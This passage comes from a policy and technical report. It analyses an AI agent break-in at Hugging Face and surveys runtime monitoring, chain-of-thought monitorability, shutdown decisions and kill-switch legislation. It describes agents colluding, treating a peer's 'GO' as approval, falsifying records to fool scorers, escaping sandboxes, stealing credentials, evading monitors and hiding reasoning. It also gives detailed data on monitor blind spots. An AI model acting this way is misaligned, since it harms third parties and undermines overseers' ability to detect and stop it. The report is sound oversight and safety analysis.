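The agents also did not need a person's approval to act. One agent hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Approval is a safeguard only if it comes from someone outside the group that wants to act, over a channel the agents cannot write to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the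 attack, over 90 percent joined in.

The NCSC also recommends logs that nobody can alter, and it is unclear how well OpenAI's logs met that standard. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records of actions in about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. The falsifications they saw were small tests aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with these findings. The investigators also could not rule out that they had missed more sophisticated falsification.

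The NCSC also recommends that outsiders be able to tell whose agent is contacting them, for instance from labels on its network traffic. With such labels, Hugging Face might have telephoned OpenAI on July 11. However, the agents sent much of their traffic through other companies' services, which could have hidden the labels.

### What a shutdown switch would have changed

Even if OpenAI had had a perfect switch in July, able to stop every agent the moment someone pressed it, Hugging Face would have been no better off with everything else unchanged. Its attackers ran their first command on July 11. OpenAI's alarm came almost 188 hours later, six days after Hugging Face had shut the attackers out. The switch could have eliminated only the 5 hours and 34 minutes between the alarm and the first stop.

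After the alarm but before they were stopped, agents read 956 entries in OpenAI's store of passwords and keys and gained administrator control of a research cluster. The alarm came at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The early hour may explain part of the delay, though the company does not say so.

A shutdown switch alone would not have prevented the incident. A legal power to order a shutdown probably would not have either, since a regulator would have known even less than OpenAI did. But OpenAI had more than six weeks of warnings before the attack, and staff who saw the message board in late May or on June 27 could have halted the tests without any new technology. Detection and judgement fell short: the first warning did not reach the right people, and the responders to the second underestimated it.

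Halting a system has limited value if no one finds out what is wrong with it. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, closed the weakness it knew about and restarted the tests within two days. The agents found another way out almost immediately. A longer pause would have helped only if staff had used it to learn that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet since May.

Faster detection combined with a stop would have made a large difference. If OpenAI had noticed the first command on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07 on July 11 and had then taken as long to act as it did on July 19, the tests would have begun to stop at 21:41. By then the agents already had keys to Hugging Face's cloud services, code repositories and private network, but they did not gain administrator-level access across several clusters or copy the source code until July 13. OpenAI would also have needed to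 warn Hugging Face so that it could cancel the stolen keys.

The agent that found the 14 user credentials posted them at 09:41 on July 10, about 19 hours before internal credentials were first obtained from Hugging Face's servers. Detecting and stopping the activity within those 19 hours would very likely have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it bases this claim on its own tests, run after the incident.

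Something close to an accidental partial shutdown also happened during the attack. Around the start of July 12, many of the agents' runs ended at once, for reasons the outside investigators could not establish. By that morning, all the central coordinators the investigators had identified were gone, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Some of the fall may have been because the agents had been learning little about the scorer. The remaining agents still collected more credentials that afternoon and took the source code overnight.

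At least one response was quicker. When the UK's AI Security Institute detected unauthorised activity during its own tests of AI models, it ended the tests and quarantined the affected environments, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Later the same day it disabled access to the models for all users.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and at first denied the sandboxes in that research environment all outbound network access. It later removed the package server from the environment. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it.

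The longer-term design assumes that any one part may fail. OpenAI says high-risk work will run behind two separate sets of network limits, one around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. A compromised program should not be able to change either set. Technical controls are also meant to stop high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service.

OpenAI is also changing how it detects and responds to problems. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New rules will specify which warnings staff must pass on, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. These rules address the mistakes of May and June more directly than a faster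 switch would. In late August, OpenAI was still developing a company-wide tool for finding and halting tests, which suggests that responders in July had to work without one.

Some of the changes reduce the agents' reasons for breaking out. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. This resembles the first step in machinery safety, which is to remove the hazard before adding guards. Experiments that OpenAI describes as preliminary suggest that the instructions and harness it already uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. However, a test meant to reveal everything a model can do may need to leave such restraints out.

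OpenAI also slowed development of new models. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them by attacking them. When OpenAI described these measures on August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and some other research was slowly resuming. The company said the work had come at significant cost and delayed its research.

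It is harder to judge how well the new containment works. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings and identify improvements, and OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the programme. But the investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not assess the planned fixes, and OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July.

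## Runtime monitoring as the trigger for a shutdown

OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for more than eleven days when the July 19 alarm led staff to stop the tests. Runtime monitoring is meant to shorten that delay. Software records what a system does, a scorer rates the record, and a score past a threshold raises an alert that prompts a person or program to act.

### From a record to a response

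For the invoice agent, the record would include each action (reading an invoice, changing a supplier's details, sending a payment) and the network connections its machine makes. It could also include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. A company with thousands of agents will also want to record log-ins and permission changes on the machines they run on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes new sensors of this kind across its research systems, along with tripwires. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password left where an intruder would look. Legitimate programs have no reason to touch it, so its alerts are rarely false.

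Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company monitored its own staff's use of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. One monitor read the model's output, including its reasoning, for most staff who used the common harnesses. A second monitor also read the model's instructions, but only in a quarter of the exchanges in which the model took an action. Because long tasks contain many actions, this sample included at least one exchange from most of them. However, the monitoring covered only a minority of agents' work in sandboxes and left out most tests. Anthropic logged most of those tests and could investigate them later, but a log can't trigger a shutdown if nobody reads it. OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning had a similar gap in July.

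The scorer can be a rule, such as one that raises an alert on the fourth change to supplier records within an hour. Rules are predictable and take little compute, but they catch only what someone anticipated. Anthropic instead had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge whether a transcript looked dangerous. One Claude model might hide another's misconduct, though Anthropic considers this unlikely. Its staff spent tens of hours checking automatic scores against transcripts and found few important misses. They also staged situations in which a monitor might deliberately overlook another copy's misconduct and saw nothing worrying. Anthropic concedes that these scenarios were few and probably not very realistic.

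In ordinary use, Anthropic's more thorough monitor flagged about 1 percent of the traffic it read. A second filter discarded 95 percent of those flags, and a summarising tool picked out the most concerning of the rest. A researcher received about 30 summaries a week. Across the whole system, staff read around 50 transcripts a week.

If a transcript worried reviewers, they reported it on the company's internal chat system and decided how much effort to put into investigating it. Because this kind of monitoring works after the fact, it is too slow to stop an attack that is already under way. It suits harm that builds slowly or that people can undo, and it can reveal a fault in a model before it does much damage.

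OpenAI has built an alert system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. With the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm, a dangerous run stops within about an hour of detection if every step meets its target. That would have been fast enough to matter at Hugging Face, where the break-in took hours to spread, but it would be far too slow to stop an instant payment. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page.

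An alert also has to reach someone who can stop the run. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring failed in July to alert the researchers conducting the test.

Checking an action before it happens is faster. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review any action that needs special permission, then block it or ask the user. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on a set of transcripts from the July incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. Blocking an action avoids the slowest steps because nobody has to decide on a shutdown, but every false alarm interrupts legitimate work.

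### Reading actions and reading reasoning

A monitor that watches the invoice agent's actions can raise an alert when the agent changes an account number. A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought might raise the alert earlier, when the agent writes that the invoice contains an instruction to replace the suppliers' details. When the actions look identical, the chain of thought can also show whether the agent is following the invoice or a clerk, who may well have asked it to correct a supplier's account number.

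The July incident was well suited to this kind of monitor. OpenAI reports that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic scorer. The July 19 security alarm, by contrast, did not at first show staff any link to Hugging Face.

However, a model's written reasoning may leave out the important part. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and it cites studies in which models omitted unflattering information. It relies on the weaker claim that when a task needs many successive steps of reasoning, a model has to write them down to get the benefit. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some evidence for this. Without a chain of thought, the model could solve only about half of the maths problems that take a person around three minutes. A model with that limit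 probably couldn't plan an hours-long break-in without writing some of the plan down, but a brief act of sabotage, such as a deliberately poor answer to a safety question, might need no written reasoning.

Training can make the chain of thought less useful for monitoring. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to keep harmful reasoning out of the text while still acting on it. Anthropic generally avoids training its models against monitors that read their reasoning. But in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the software that assigns rewards, and the company does not know how much this affected the model.

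A monitor that can already see a model's actions may gain less than expected from also reading its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one, Anthropic's monitor caught 94 percent of attempts by a model that wrote no extended reasoning and 97 percent of attempts by one that did. The comparison is rough, because a model that can't reason at length may also be clumsier and easier to catch. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught 96 percent of a set of conversations chosen for stealth, but only 72 percent of artificial examples that Anthropic had written to resemble high-stakes misconduct. In some of the misses, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

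### Why most alerts are false

Engineers judge a monitor by two rates. The detection rate is the share of dangerous cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The staff who answer the alerts care more about a third number, the share of alerts that are real, and this depends heavily on how rare danger is. If *N* is the number of sessions, *D* the number of dangerous ones, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

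share of alerts that are real = *d* × *D* / (*d* × *D* + *f* × (*N* − *D*)).

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor detects 80 percent of the dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 8 dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alerts are real, and it misses 2 dangerous sessions.

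If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes 168 staff hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts, including weekends. Each person checks 48 alerts a shift and sees a real one every two or three days. Someone who marked every alert as false without reading it would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

The table shows how different improvements would change this. The last row uses figures from Anthropic's second filter, which discards 95 percent of flags and kept four of the five staged attacks in a small test.

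| Monitor | Real alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share real | Hours to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 168 |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 168 |
| One-tenth the false-alarm rate | 8 | 100 | 7.4% | 18 |
| A second filter added | 6.4 | 50 | 11% | 9 |

Perfect detection would catch the two missed sessions but would hardly help the staff. The second filter makes their job manageable, but it raises the number of dangerous sessions missed each day from 2 to 3.6. Anthropic has seen a later filter lose incidents in this way. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the later filter focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic regularly changes its filters and does not measure how each change affects detection.

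In real monitoring, false alarms can outnumber real incidents as heavily as in the invented example. Anthropic says an earlier monitor of its staff's use of its coding tool raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software removed the common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search for models that had reached the open internet. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a search of 481 million transcripts would produce about 481,000 false alarms.

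People also become less careful when nearly everything they check is harmless. Anthropic's coding tool usually asks staff to approve any command not on their list of permitted commands. The company found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suggests that staff had relaxed because almost all their checks turned up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically.

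Connecting such a monitor directly to a company-wide shutdown would be a mistake, since the monitor in the example would cause 125 false trips for every justified one. A narrower automatic stop can be justified even with that many false alarms. If a dangerous session would do $20 million of damage, an alert with a 0.8 percent chance of being real justifies any response that costs less than about $159,000. Suspending a single agent for an hour usually costs far less, so software could do it automatically while someone reads the transcript. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows similar logic and applies only to the most severe alerts. If the rule applied to all 1,000 false alarms in the example and staff failed to clear 5 percent of them in time, it would halt harmless work 50 times a day.

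### What an average detection rate hides

The 80 percent in the example treats every dangerous session as equally hard to detect. Real monitors do much better on some kinds of danger than on others. Anthropic reports these results for its more thorough monitor:

| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena attempts, with the model's reasoning | 97% |
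| Successful secret tasks in an internal test of Mythos Preview | 93% |
| A public set of hard cases for monitors | 87% |
| Real internal transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 5 of 7 |
| The best attack strategy devised by a person | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor did best on the artificial transcripts. It missed two of the seven real ones, although seven cases are too few to establish a miss rate. It almost never caught one strategy, which came from a METR staff member whom Anthropic had allowed to attack the system.

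An average of these figures would mean little, because it would depend on how many tests of each kind Anthropic ran. An operator needs to know which attacks get through, and whether an agent or an intruder is likely to find them. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't exploit the weaknesses without being told about them. When asked to guess the monitoring system's most important weaknesses, the model did not name the ones the company knew of.

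A headline detection rate can also hide how a monitor fails. Suppose a developer stages 40 attacks and runs its monitor ten times on each. The monitor never flags 20 of them, flags 8 every time, and flags the other 12 only on some runs. The developer could truthfully report that the monitor caught 50 percent of the attacks, because it flagged 20 of them at least once in ten tries. The same monitor would do worse if it read each session only once. Over the 400 runs, the 8 attacks it always flags produce 80 detections and the 12 it sometimes flags produce between 12 and 108, so its detection rate on a single run is between 23 and 47 percent.

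If each attack instead had an independent 50 percent chance of detection on every run, the number expected to escape all ten would be

40 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.04.

The developer would have to repeat the exercise about 25 times to see one such escape, so twenty escapes in a single exercise can't be due to chance. Something about those attacks makes the monitor miss them, and it will almost certainly miss them on an eleventh run too. Running the same monitor again helps only with the 12 erratic cases, and each extra run adds false alarms.

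A better version of the same monitor may share its weaknesses. After Anthropic changed its monitor to reason before giving a verdict, the monitor largely stopped 7.5 of the METR tester's ten strategies, up from 5, counting partial successes. The best strategy still worked almost every time. The new version also flagged 1 percent of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3 percent. To catch what such a monitor misses, an operator needs a different source of evidence, such as the bank's list of new payees.

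Monitors can also become less effective when a model can practise evading them. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught, so that they would be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every example often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it brought about 40 percent of the examples below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. The result is still a good reason not to show agents the verdicts of the monitor that watches them.

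### OpenAI's claim about the July breach

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, many were active for days, and the monitor needed to catch only one of them to raise an alarm. A day would also have been ample time to end the tests under the new rules.

But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied closely, so it knew that agents might use a package server as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour when it reviewed millions of old transcripts. If the company used the same knowledge to adjust its live monitor, a good result on the July transcripts is weak evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, which may look quite different.

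The claim also covers only detection, not false alarms. A monitor that paged the security team about every agent would have caught the July activity too, so it matters how many other pages the system would have sent in those weeks. A more convincing test would lock the monitor's settings beforehand, hide unfamiliar attacks in ordinary traffic, and count catches and false alarms. Anthropic did a very small version of this for its second filter when it mixed five staged transcripts into a day's traffic.

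Paging staff also doesn't guarantee that they will stop a run. On June 27, staff received an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The critical essay *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* objects to the word "could", arguing that nobody should dismiss models messaging one another or reaching the internet. The new rule for severe alerts addresses this problem better than the new monitor does, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

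The old transcripts also show that a monitor can be useful well before an emergency. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind most of the attack and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. These trends could have led OpenAI to correct the training or delay the tests, even if a single attempt might not have justified stopping anything. The company now plans to set thresholds for intervening during training.

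### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's main improvement in detection since July depends on readable reasoning, but its newest flagship model's reasoning is harder to read. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in the company's own tests. Monitorability here means the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

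OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones that gave it a reason to evade monitoring. The news site Forkast reports that Astra could control the content of its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its chain of thought caught less than 11 percent of the misbehaviour. At that rate, the monitor in the earlier example would catch about one of the ten dangerous sessions, and only about one in a thousand of its alerts would flag a dangerous session.

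Part of the cause may be Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which some of the model's reasoning never appears as ordinary language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the first news report on it had caused undue alarm and that the company had put limits on the technique. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic had listed developments that would cast doubt on its own safety assessment, including a capable model doing "dramatically more" of its reasoning outside text that people can understand. It is unclear whether Astra goes that far.

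OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* accepts that models of this class could evade the company's reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That lower likelihood is reassuring about a model acting on its own, but less so about a hijacked one, because a fraudster who can hide instructions in an invoice can add an instruction to avoid detection.

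OpenAI plans to keep investigating the decline and calls readable reasoning a core goal of its research. It also wants to develop ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Anthropic has done limited work of this kind by directly examining its models' internal workings. These methods cannot yet replace monitoring of reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that such monitoring "has no good substitute now", as The Stack reports. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring of reasoning will very probably be unable to do the job that developers now give it.

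The network sensors, permission logs and tripwires that OpenAI is adding will work even if a model writes down very little. They generally respond later, because they can only detect what an agent has already done. With the invoice agent, the first sign would be a changed account number. The company could make up for some of this delay by holding every such change for a day before paying the new account.

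## Deciding to shut down, and who has the authority

A monitor's alert doesn't stop an AI system until a person or a program acts on it. Someone has to judge whether the evidence justifies a shutdown, and must have the power to act on that judgement before the harm is done.

### How much time there is to decide

Some harms grow minute by minute, like the stolen payments in the earlier example. Others happen all at once and nobody can undo them, such as an instant transfer of a company's whole bank balance. A shutdown prevents that kind of harm only if

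detection time + decision time + stopping time < time to harm,

with the clock starting when the dangerous behaviour starts.

Suppose the fraudster's message leads the invoice agent to prepare a single transfer that will empty the account in 20 minutes. The monitor raises an alert after 5 minutes, the person on duty takes 30 minutes to read the transcript and decide, and the bank takes another 5 to cancel the agent's key. The agent is stopped after 40 minutes, which is 20 minutes too late. If the company had tested each part separately, all three would have passed, because the monitor detected the attack, the person made the right decision and the bank cancelled the key as instructed.

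Even with instant detection, the shutdown would take 35 minutes, and with instant cancellation as well it would take 30, which is still too slow to prevent the harm. The company has to make the decision in under 10 minutes or delay the harm. If software suspends the payment tool as soon as the alert arrives, the shutdown takes 10 minutes. If the bank holds large transfers for an hour, the time to harm rises from 20 minutes to 80, and the person can still take half an hour to decide.

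These times vary, so averages can mislead. If a duty officer answers in 5 minutes nine times out of ten and in two hours the tenth time, the average is 16.5 minutes, which matches neither case. The company needs to know how often the total exceeds the time to harm. A fraudster who knows the rota can also choose a time when the response will be slow. The time to harm is usually the hardest number to estimate. Before the attack on Hugging Face, nobody could have said how many hours the agents would need to spread through its systems.

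### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI limits the decision time by requiring staff to pause an activity unless they can clear a severe alert within 30 minutes. On September 2, 2026, the company wrote to House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were also building automated shutdown capabilities (The Next Web, 2026). People make the decision for now, but OpenAI eventually wants a monitoring system with several levels of response, in which software would shut down the most serious cases with no person involved.

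Under this rule, a person who wants to keep a system running has to show that the alarm is false, whereas ordinarily a person who wants to stop it has to show that it is dangerous. That makes sense for research, where a needless pause wastes some computing time and a missed attack could do far more harm. It would be harder to justify for a system that a hospital depends on.

The rule is still too slow to stop harm that happens as fast as the 20-minute transfer, which is presumably why OpenAI wants software to handle some cases on its own.

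The rule helps more when responders are undecided than when they are confident but wrong. The responders who let the test continue on June 27 might have done the same under the new rule, by classing the alarm as false within half an hour. The rule's effect depends largely on what OpenAI accepts as proof that an alarm is false. If responders had had to explain every flagged action, not just identify the test it came from, they would have been more likely to find that agents had gained administrator control of the server.

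Outsiders can't yet tell how well the rule works. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Greg Casar's office asked how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorisation, and about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*, Casar criticised OpenAI's reply to Congress for omitting a log of the hack.

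### When software should act alone

An automatic stop is faster than a person but also acts on false alarms. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *r* the chance that a person would confirm a real alert in time, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of a stop. Compared with waiting for a person, the automatic stop is worth having when

*q* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

The left side is the extra harm the software prevents per alert, and the right side is the loss from its false trips. The formula assumes that the software always acts in time and that the person never misjudges an alert, so it overstates how well both perform.

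Suppose that one alert in ten is real and that a real attack would cost $1 million:

| Situation | Extra harm prevented per alert | Cost of false trips per alert | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending one tool costs $10,000; a person would be in time half the time | $50,000 | $9,000 | Automatic stop |
| The same, but the harm takes days, so a person would be in time 99 percent of the time | $1,000 | $9,000 | Wait for a person |
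| The only stop is company-wide and costs $100,000; a person would be in time half the time | $50,000 | $90,000 | Wait for a person |

In the last case, the company should wait for a person, even though half of the real attacks will then succeed. If the shutdown control were narrower, the company could accept the risk of letting software use it instead of waiting.

The harm a stop can do also depends on when it happens. Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can usually halt safely, with a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut a plant down in sequence. On a railway, halting one train also affects the others on the line. Stopping an agent halfway through moving patient records to a new database is more like stopping the plant. An automatic control for the agent might block new tasks, let the current transfer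 finish or reverse it, and then switch the hospital to a backup. Designers have to work out that sequence beforehand because there will be no time during an emergency.

Automatic stops also give attackers a new way to cause a shutdown. Someone who knows what triggers the monitor could hide a sentence in an invoice to make the agent write something suspicious. That would shut down the company's payments, even though the attacker had no access to the switch.

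If software suspends single agents automatically, each suspension can stay in force until a person lifts, extends or widens it. A person would decide on broader stops, with something like OpenAI's rule to prevent endless delay. This arrangement doesn't cover fast harm that only a broad stop would prevent. In those cases, the operator has to rely on containment or accept more false trips.

### Stops that nobody used

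Perez's analysis of AI incidents offers some evidence about how often people fail to use a stop they have. He worked from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026. After using 80 of them to develop his questions, he had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex answer the questions separately for the other 1,400. He removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. The remaining 1,213 divide as follows:

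| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but someone would have had to build the technology | 126 |
| No stop was possible even in principle | 0 |

Institutions made most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew 76 systems themselves, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Built-in technical stops, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

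Perez concludes that where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly legal, since the authority to stop the system was missing in 506 of 632 cases. One of his examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Researchers and litigants challenged it for years, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it.

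The conclusion has little bearing on emergency shutdowns of agents, because only 5 of the 506 legal gaps involved agentic systems and only 13 involved physical harm. Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases. The legal total also depends on Perez's choice to count deepfakes and similar material on online platforms as legal gaps. Reliable screening of such material is not technically feasible, and he acknowledges that other readers might class many of these gaps as technical.

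The 340 unused stops are more relevant to the decision to shut down. Perez's figures imply that agentic systems kept running in 82 incidents, and that in 47 of these someone could have stopped the system but did not, while in the other 35 the technology or authority to stop it was missing. Failure to use an existing stop may therefore have been the more common problem for agents.

This finding is tentative because the numbers are small and Perez's agentic systems include self-driving cars and patrol robots, which differ a good deal from software that pays invoices. The two models initially agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of all incidents, and they were also less reliable in judging how autonomous a system was. When Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. The database also has almost nothing on agents that resist.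 Perez found two such incidents. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, the Grok chatbot resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it.

### What the laws and bills provide

Few laws specify who may stop a running AI system. Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found that seven had binding stop requirements, but only three of those apply to a system in operation. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies commit the companies to delay or withhold dangerous models, but none provides for halting a model already running. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* reported in July 2026 that US lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI.

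Three American proposals put the decision in different hands:

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers a stop | Outside check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The developer | Conditions in the developer's own safety protocol | A yearly independent audit | Vetoed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | Review by a federal appeals court | Introduced in the House; no record of passage |
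| California's "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" (November 2026) | The developer first, then the state | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Court review, and an investigation after each order | Recommendations only |

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), combined a shutdown requirement with outside audits. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training began, the developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and the operation of the model and its derivatives. This requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to weights that other people had downloaded.

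The developer would also have had to describe in detail when it would order a full shutdown, and to take account of any disruption to critical infrastructure. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked its compliance every year, and the state's Attorney General could have asked to see the full audit report. But because the developer set its own conditions for a shutdown, it could have made them so demanding that they would hardly ever apply, and an auditor checking whether it had followed its protocol might have found nothing wrong.

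California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. An expert report commissioned by the state and published in June 2025 avoided the subject, according to Slashdot's *California AI policy report warns of irreversible harms*. By November 2026, Newsom was promoting a power that SB 1047 had not included, for the state itself to order a shutdown.

#### The federal bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The text is dated July 13, so they had drafted at least this version before the disclosure. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

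These companies would need to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling a model or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version.

In an emergency, the Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. A company that disregarded the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

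Four kinds of incident would allow such an order:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

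The bill's loss-of-control trigger is very broad. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the bill's text does not require a catastrophe. If the invoice agent ran on a covered model and followed the fraudster's instructions, it would be pursuing a goal that nobody at the company intended. The Secretary could then arguably intervene even if the company lost only a few thousand dollars, although the action would have to be proportionate.

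The trigger is too narrow in another way, because it requires that an incident has already occurred. An official with good evidence that a model was about to cause a disaster could not act on that evidence alone. The model's preparations might themselves count as concealment or loss of control, but they might not if a person had directed them.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing". The exclusion makes sense because testers often provoke a model into resisting shutdown, and the government should not treat each success as an emergency. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when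 the agents left their test environment, and OpenAI could argue that it covered the whole run. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that affects nothing outside the test.

The fine may also be too small to make a company comply. A penalty of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from the system would lose more revenue by obeying the order than it would pay in fines for refusing. The government could also ask a court to compel the company, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business cost.

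#### California's proposal

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) calls for verified protocols for shutting models down and for authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This press release accompanied "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a report the California Government Operations Agency wrote after consulting the state's emergency-services office and four outside experts.

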